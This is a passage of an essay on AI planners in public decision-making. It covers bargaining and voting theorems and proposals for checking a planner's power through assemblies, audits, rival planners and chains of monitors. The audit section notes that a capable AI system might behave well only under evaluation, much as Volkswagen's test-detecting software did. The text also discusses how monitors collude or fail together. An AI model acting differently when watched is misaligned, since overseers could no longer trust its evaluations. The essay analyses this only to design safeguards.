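A better rule can reduce the need for monitoring. At Alanya, the fisher whose turn it was at the best site would be there at dawn and see any intruder. A planner that looked for rules people could easily check themselves might achieve more than one that used cameras to enforce rules that were hard to check.

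### Dividing the gains

The four-day week raises the fleet's total profit from £7,000 to £16,000. An equal split of the extra £9,000 would give each crew £900. But the owner of the largest boat may want a share based on past catches, and a crew with no other work may ask for more because it needs the money. An AI system can calculate how much each crew would get under each rule, but it can't establish which rule is fair by calculation.

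Disputes over shares can ruin a deal even when people agree on the science. For much of the time since 2010, the countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic broadly accepted scientific advice on the total safe catch but could not agree on how to divide it. Each set its own quota, and the quotas added up to more than the advised total.

People also have reason to hide how much a deal is worth to them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved how much damage this can do. Suppose one crew might sell a fishing day to another. Using the day is worth somewhere between £0 and £1,000 to each crew. Every amount in that range is equally likely, the two values are independent, and each crew knows only its own.

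Ideally, the seller would sell the day whenever the buyer values it more. This happens half the time, and the average difference is then £1,000/3, so the expected gain is 1/2 × £1,000/3, or about £167.

Now let each crew name a price, and let them trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each has a reason to shade its price. When both do this as well as they can, they name

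- buyer's price = 2/3 × value + £83
- seller's price = 2/3 × cost + £250

wherever a trade is possible. If the day is worth £600 to the buyer and £400 to the seller, the buyer offers £483 and the seller asks £517. They fail to trade, although a sale would have made them £200 better off between them.

In general, they trade only when the difference is at least £250. The probability of this is 9/32, and the average difference is then £500. The expected gain is therefore 9/32 × £500, or about £141, which is about 16% less than the ideal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this case.

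Their theorem applies whenever two people have private, independent values and neither knows in advance whether a sale would be worthwhile. In that case, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both sides must want to take part and nobody adds money from outside. An outsider could remove any incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's valuation of £400 and paying the seller the buyer's valuation of £600. But the outsider would lose £200, the entire gain from the trade.

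Smarter agents can't avoid this loss, since the proof already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models played a trading game with partly hidden information and achieved 62% of the surplus, against 59% for people. Newer models may get closer to the limit set by the proof.

Changing the situation can reduce the loss. As the number of buyers and sellers of identical fishing days grows, each crew has less effect on the price, and the loss shrinks quickly. Two crews that own a day in equal shares can also reach an efficient result under some procedures, because neither knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell. But adding people usually makes a deal harder to reach if everyone must consent.

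Krier proposes a way to deal with people who hold out for an absurd price. Each member of a group would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one joint offer at a common price. He thinks members would then do best by being honest, but this is true only if nobody's figure can affect the price. Suppose a wind-farm company needs three boats to leave part of the bay and will pay up to £7,500 in total. The captains would accept £1,000, £1,200 and £2,000, so the lowest common price they would all accept is £2,000. If the third captain claims he needs £2,400, the company still pays, and each captain gets £400 more.

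Krier would also tax people on the value they claim, which discourages exaggeration. But the tax would fall on honest people too, such as a fisher who would refuse almost any price for the spot where her family has fished for generations.

### Choosing between conflicting values

The dispute becomes harder when it is about more than fish and money. Suppose the village has to choose between unlimited fishing, a four-day limit and closing the bay to protect its seals. Three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

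| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing crews | Unlimited | Limit | Closure |
| Hotel owners | Limit | Closure | Unlimited |
| Seal protectors | Closure | Unlimited | Limit |

The seal protectors rank the limit last because they expect unlimited fishing to fail and lead to a permanent ban. Two of the three groups prefer unlimited fishing to the limit, two prefer the limit to closure, and two prefer closure to unlimited fishing. Whatever the village chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

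In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a problem of this kind can't be avoided by finding a cleverer way to combine people's rankings. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
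- No single person's ranking always decides.

An AI planner can calculate the result of every known voting rule, but it can't find a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, because no such rule exists.

Voters can also try to manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the village first votes between unlimited fishing and the limit, then between the winner and closure. If everyone votes honestly, unlimited fishing wins the first vote and closure wins the second, which is the worst result for the crews. If the crews pretend to prefer the limit in the first vote, it wins both. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule has this weakness. Somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking under any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, allows at least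 three options to win, and doesn't let one voter dictate the result.

Voting can still be useful despite these theorems. If everyone had agreed that the limit was a compromise between the other two options, nobody would have ranked it last, and it would have beaten both. Discussion might sometimes bring people to a shared view like this. A village could also ask how strongly people feel, but it would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues gave this as a drawback of scoring systems, and the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead.

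AI can also help design a voting rule for a particular community. The handbook introduced by Pournaras and colleagues describes AI systems that learn voting rules from past decisions or from what satisfies a community. It also reports that in the Swiss city of Aarau and other cities, a fairer voting method produced more winning projects and represented more voters. These gains are easier to achieve when a city can fund many small projects than when it has to decide whether to open or close a single bay.

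Krier would settle some questions by how much people are willing to pay and others by an equal vote. In the village, the crews might want to auction the bay while the seal protectors want to vote on it. An AI system could show who would win under each method, but the village would have to choose the method.

### A planner that knows everyone's secrets

A superhuman planner might be able to infer what people value without asking them. It could use crews' fuel receipts, bank records, messages and past catches to work out that a fishing day is worth £400 to one crew and £600 to another. It could then set the price at £500, and both would accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit would no longer apply because the values would not be private. Across many such pairs, the average gain would rise from £141 to £167.

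The same knowledge would stop false voting from working, because the planner would already know everyone's true ranking. Arrow's theorem would still apply, since it holds even when those rankings are known. The planner would therefore still have to choose between the crews, the hotels and the seals.

People would have to give up privacy to gain the extra £26. The planner would have to watch them closely enough to learn what they would otherwise hide, and those who lost out as a result would start paying in cash or talking in person. To stay accurate, the planner would have to monitor cash payments and in-person conversations too.

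A planner that escapes the theorem by removing privacy also changes who gets the gains, and it strengthens whoever runs it even if its plans are efficient. The seller can hope for more than £400 because the buyer doesn't know that £400 is enough. If all sales went through a planner that knew both values, its operator could pay the seller £401, charge the buyer £599 and keep £198. More worthwhile trades would happen, but the crews could gain almost nothing from them. The operator might also learn from the same records which captain has to accept any terms because he is behind on his loan, and which one is likely to organise a protest.

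Krier hopes that cryptography can protect people's secrets while their agents negotiate. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it. A captain could prove that his recorded catch was within the limit without showing where he had fished. This would be useful for monitoring, but it can't recover the lost 16%, because the theorem already allows for a perfectly trustworthy go-between who keeps every secret. The difficulty is getting a captain to tell the go-between the truth about how much he values a free Thursday, which no document can prove.

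Some problems can be solved without such knowledge. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose payments that depend on how far each person's action is from the average and on a result everyone can observe. In the bay, a crew that fished more days than average would pay for each extra day, and a crew that fished fewer would receive money. The price per day would depend on the fish count in the next survey. In their model, such payments lead to efficient outcomes without anyone disclosing private information. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the theorem is about a sale that either side can refuse, while a regulator can require every boat to take part. The village would need an honest count of the fish and the authority to collect the payments, but not the captains' bank records.

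## Can a society use AI planners without concentrating power?

In the fishing village, somebody still had to count the fish honestly and collect the payments. Every AI planner depends on people for jobs like these, and power concentrates when a few people hold all of them. Six proposals are meant to spread these jobs among more people by changing who controls things such as a planner's objective, its training or its off switch.

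### Let the public choose the objective

Under one proposal, an elected body or a citizens' assembly sets the objective, and the planner only works out how to reach it. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Such groups can deal with hard questions about values. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and a year later 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban.

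AI has so far helped citizens shape policy in modest ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that fifty Seoul residents discussed climate policy while an AI system summarised other citizens' comments for them. In Japan, the party Team Mirai, which won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' problems into draft proposals. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men, and it puts divisive issues to a direct vote instead of taking a position.

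The proposal depends on people being able to settle the goal before they see the means. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers had AI agents speak for simulated Americans and draft rules for swarms of AI systems. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed so quickly that drafting ended at the earliest possible round. Serious disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget between four priorities. Real councillors may behave differently from simulated citizens, but they too can all vote for "fair and efficient transport" while disagreeing about who should pay for it.

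So the objective needs weights, and people may not know their weights until they see the policies those weights lead to. Suppose an assembly decides in advance that a pound taken from a poor driver counts as much as £1.50 of saved time. On the earlier figures, the planner would choose the £8 road charge over the £4 one. Then a care worker who drives in on 240 days a year points out that she will pay £1,920, and the assembly decides that its weight was too low. The planner made no mistake, but the assembly learned what it wanted by looking at the policy chosen to meet its objective.

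The means of achieving an objective can also raise issues the objective left out, such as whether cameras should record everyone's journeys. Bullock and colleagues call politics and administration "indistinct" aspects of government for this kind of reason. In a more realistic version of the proposal, the planner would repeatedly offer plans for several sets of weights, and the assembly would revise the weights after seeing them. But whoever runs the planner could then influence the assembly by choosing which plans to show it, so the assembly would need the right to request a plan for any weights it liked.

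### Delegate one task, as to a central bank

Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because the boom comes first and the inflation later. Since everyone knows this, few people believe a government that promises low inflation. Many countries deal with this problem by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, with a narrow goal fixed by law. A legislature could give an AI planner a similar mandate for a single task and keep control of its objective and off switch.

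Central banks have a fairly good record. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that greater independence made monetary policy more disciplined and credible, especially in democracies. The effect is slow and modest. According to a European Central Bank blog post described by Cyprus Mail (2026), an average reform raised credibility, meaning how close inflation came to its target, by 6% after ten years. Jung works at the European Central Bank, which has an interest in the result.

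Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, likewise find that central bank independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. But in a policy brief the same year, Athanasopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that studies conflict and that economists have not reached a full consensus. After 2016, governments passed reforms that increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7, according to Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central bank independence*.

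Central banks can be independent and still accountable. They publish minutes, their heads testify to legislatures, and politicians choose the next head. Rost argues that this works because legislators, with help from staff economists, can check for themselves whether inflation is on target. In Britain, the Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme circumstances. These orders lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them, and no government has yet used this power.

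A planner for the road charge could fit this model, because the council could set a target speed for traffic and anyone could check whether traffic met it. A planner for the whole tax system would be much harder to hold to account, because no single number measures how good a tax system is.

It also matters who can withdraw an AI planner's mandate. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies but made an exception for the Federal Reserve (Fortune, 2026). It voted 5–4 to let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she fights President Trump's attempt to fire her for alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president could still remove a governor by establishing legal cause more carefully. An American agency that ran an AI planner would probably not get the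 exception. The president could then replace its head whenever he disliked a plan, so delegating planning to the agency would add to his power.

### Give the critics planners of their own

If a mayor has the only AI planner, her opponents have to argue against forecasts they can't reproduce. Giving opposition parties, courts and citizens rival planners as capable as the government's would spread access and computing power.

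A human precedent is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in 1974 so that it would not have to depend on the president's figures. In 2017 the office estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade, although Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes the fullest case for doing something similar with AI. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) calls for AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs and contest power. He cites research that found American politicians worked harder where newspapers covered them more closely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, summarises Hall as arguing that better AI systems would not bring about these benefits by themselves.

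Hall divides the task into three layers. AI has to inform people well, represent them faithfully and operate under rules that its developers can't change at will. His experiments show problems with the first two. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few established newspapers. An AI system that advised shareholders on how to vote matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its advice.

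The third layer is the hardest. Hall asks what would happen if someone told their agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. Several AI companies have published principles for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. He suggests that a company could agree to let outside reviewers halt its work if its competitors do the same. This would reduce its fear of falling behind, but somebody would have to verify that the competitors complied. Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta, admits that neither government nor competition nor public demand is yet strong enough to make companies share power.

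An AI planner, even an excellent one, can only give the opposition better arguments, and a mayor with a majority can still win the vote. Rival planners may also make the same errors, especially if they come from one developer. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide authority among people, the state, companies and AI systems, much as a federal constitution divides it among governments. But whoever trained an AI system could in practice hold any authority given to it.

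### Publish, audit, expire and test

Other safeguards would limit what developers can hide in training and officials can hide in the data. The council would publish the objective, its weights and the planner's reasons. Outside auditors would test the system. Each plan would start with a trial and lapse after a few years unless the council renewed it.

Audits can miss a fraud for years. Marinovic and Szydlowski write that Volkswagen executives may have known of the company's manipulated emissions tests as early as 2007, eight years before the scandal broke. Software in the cars detected the official test and reduced emissions during it. A capable AI system might similarly behave well only under evaluation. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Marinovic and Szydlowski add that people who repeatedly get away with manipulation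 start to think their monitors are ineffective, which encourages more manipulation.

Outside monitors can still help. When external examiners sat in on tests in some Italian school classes, scores fell, apparently because there was less cheating. Scores also fell in other classes at the same schools.

Expiry dates require those who want to keep a plan to win approval for it again, but renewal can become routine. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax still formally expires every April, and Parliament has always renewed it. A council would also find it hard to let a road charge lapse once the bus service depended on the revenue.

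Another weakness of trials is that a policy that works in one place may not work in another. The company Opower tested identical energy-saving treatments in 14 experiments with 550,000 American households. Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the effects differed significantly from site to site, according to an abstract quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution. A city should therefore try its road charge in several randomly chosen districts, including some that didn't volunteer.

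### Send AI agents to speak for the public

Few people have time to read a long plan or attend a hearing, so an AI agent could do this for them. Anthis and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested such "pluralistic agents" with 746 American adults. Each person took part in three processes on AI safety topics, in random order, and in each one divided a budget between four priorities. When the topic was privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

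| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People rated the debate between agents about as fair as speaking for themselves. According to the paper's abstract, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and on the ratings in the paper's table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion, so people who send an agent may miss some of the arguments that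 would have changed their minds.

In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions between agents, the researchers measured how much influence each simulated person had:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the gaps between the person's budget and the group's)

Suppose someone wants to give the four priorities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group gives each 25%. The gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which total 40, so the similarity is 80. People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents running on Claude Opus 5. Agents running on Mistral Large had the least.

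If people choose their own agents, those with better models or pushier instructions will have more say, but if everyone gets the same model, its developer can influence every citizen's representative at once. Limits on how much each agent may say would reduce the advantage of long messages, but nobody has tested them in this system. Agents may also change as they work. In one of Hall's experiments, agents with repetitive, grinding tasks were more likely to start voicing grievances in Marxist terms.

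No participant in the study debated with another human, and no real budget depended on the result. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, and four in five were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate the system. Specialists at the July 2026 workshop in Seoul that *Supercooperation* describes also had doubts. In a poll, they agreed most with the prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would fail under the pressures of real politics.

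### Leave decisions where they are

The simplest proposal is to have AI advise the people who already make decisions and leave the decisions to them. A traffic warden could ask an AI system how the baker's van affects the buses, then decide whether to fine the baker. Enforcement would stay with people who can refuse to carry it out, and one district's mistake would not automatically spread to the others. Participants in the Seoul workshop generally agreed that AI works best in such narrow, supporting roles, though this was their judgement and not a measured result.

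Local control can become a formality if everyone follows the same advice. If parking wardens in ten districts accept nine out of ten recommendations from one system, its developer has more influence over parking than any one warden. A city could detect this by recording how often wardens depart from the advice and whether they do so in different ways.

The centre may also take the decisions back. National parliaments in the European Union can object to a proposed law if they think the matter should be left to member states. If objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments used this "yellow card" against a proposed law on collective action, such as strikes, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments, and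 Rost notes that the Commission can keep a proposal unchanged after the review. A right to object would therefore protect a district less than a right to refuse.

Leaving decisions to local governments prevents power from concentrating in a central government, but it can preserve the concentrated power of local rulers, who are not always kinder. Southern states in the US invoked "states' rights" to protect racial segregation for decades, and Black citizens needed federal courts and laws to end it.

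### Who guards the guardians?

Each proposal relies on somebody to keep watch. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question. If every guard needs another, the chain never ends, but Hurwicz thought there were several ways to end it. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have the ethics and the authority to stop others from breaking the rules. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Guards can also form a circle. For example, a council could watch the planner, an auditor the council, and a court the auditor, while the council watches the court.

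Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, replies that a circle is vulnerable to collusion and shows how even deals between neighbours can make a chain of guards fail. Suppose an auditor finds a flaw that would cost a developer a £1 million fine. The developer would pay up to £1 million for silence, so the auditor needs a reward of at least that much for reporting the flaw. That reward tempts him to invent flaws. If a second checker would catch only half of the invented flaws, the fine for inventing one has to be at least £2 million. The second checker then needs a reward of at least £2 million to refuse a bribe from a lying auditor.

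If this continues, the reward doubles at every step and passes £1 billion with the eleventh checker. Strulovici proves that when guards have no ethical motives and their checks sometimes fail, no limited set of rewards can keep such a chain honest. An AI auditor trained to refuse bribes might serve as the intervenor, but someone would still have to guard the company that trained it.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, is more hopeful and designs a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the job. A council could similarly plant an occasional error in a plan and pay the auditor for finding it. Strulovici calls Rahman's scheme ingenious but points out that it fails if the person who hires the monitor colludes with the person being monitored, which here would mean the council colluding with the developer.

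The question has a different answer for each proposal:

| Proposal | Main guardian | How the guardian could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public sets the objective | Assembly or council | Sees only the plans it is shown |
| Central bank model | Legislature | Can't tell whether the planner is doing its job |
| Rival planners | Opposition and courts | Rent their planners from the government's supplier |
| Openness and audit | Auditors | Want the developer's next contract |
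| Agents for the public | Each citizen | Never reads what the agent said |
| Local decisions | Local officials | Accept whatever the system recommends |

Several safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a city has five safeguards that each miss 30% of bad plans. If they fail independently, all five miss only about one bad plan in 400. But if they all use the same AI model, and that model can't detect what is wrong with 10% of bad plans, at least one bad plan in ten gets through, however many safeguards using that model the city adds.

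Checks on the planner are also weaker when they all depend on one body. If the assembly, the auditors and the citizens' agents can report only to the council, they achieve nothing when the council doesn't understand their reports or chooses to ignore them. A city would be better protected if some of its checks used another developer's model, some used no AI, and a court could suspend a plan without the council's permission. It would also need enough trained staff to manage traffic while the planner was off.

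### What the safeguards cost

Checks slow down government, even when AI systems do the work. Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. He would require human approval for major steps, such as releasing a powerful new model, and relax that requirement for other steps.

A veto can also give power to the wrong people. In eighteenth-century Poland, any single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers only had to bribe one member to prevent reforms that might have strengthened the country, and by 1795 they had divided Poland among themselves. If every district, auditor and court could block an AI-designed plan, a property developer who disliked the plan would only have to persuade one of them to block it.

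The harm from a good policy that nobody adopts is hard to see. In 1960 and 1961, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more evidence on thalidomide, and her caution spared the United States most of the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. Congress tightened the rules for new drugs in 1962. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall that critics have complained since then of a "drug lag" that keeps useful medicines from patients. It is much harder to identify a patient who died waiting for a drug than a child whom thalidomide injured.

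A country that accepts these delays might also lose ground to one that doesn't. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the Seoul workshop that governments accountable to their citizens fall behind those that put growth first. He puts the chance that things go well at about one in five.

How long a plan should be reviewed depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. If the £4 road charge saves 10,000 hours a day, delaying it for a year's review would waste 2.5 million hours over 250 working days. If one such plan in ten is harmful, reviewing all ten for a year would waste 22.5 million hours by delaying the nine good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harmful plan would do more damage than that. That is unlikely for a charge the council can cancel within a week. A plan to replace the city's police with machines could deserve a much longer review, because people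 might be unable to reverse it later.
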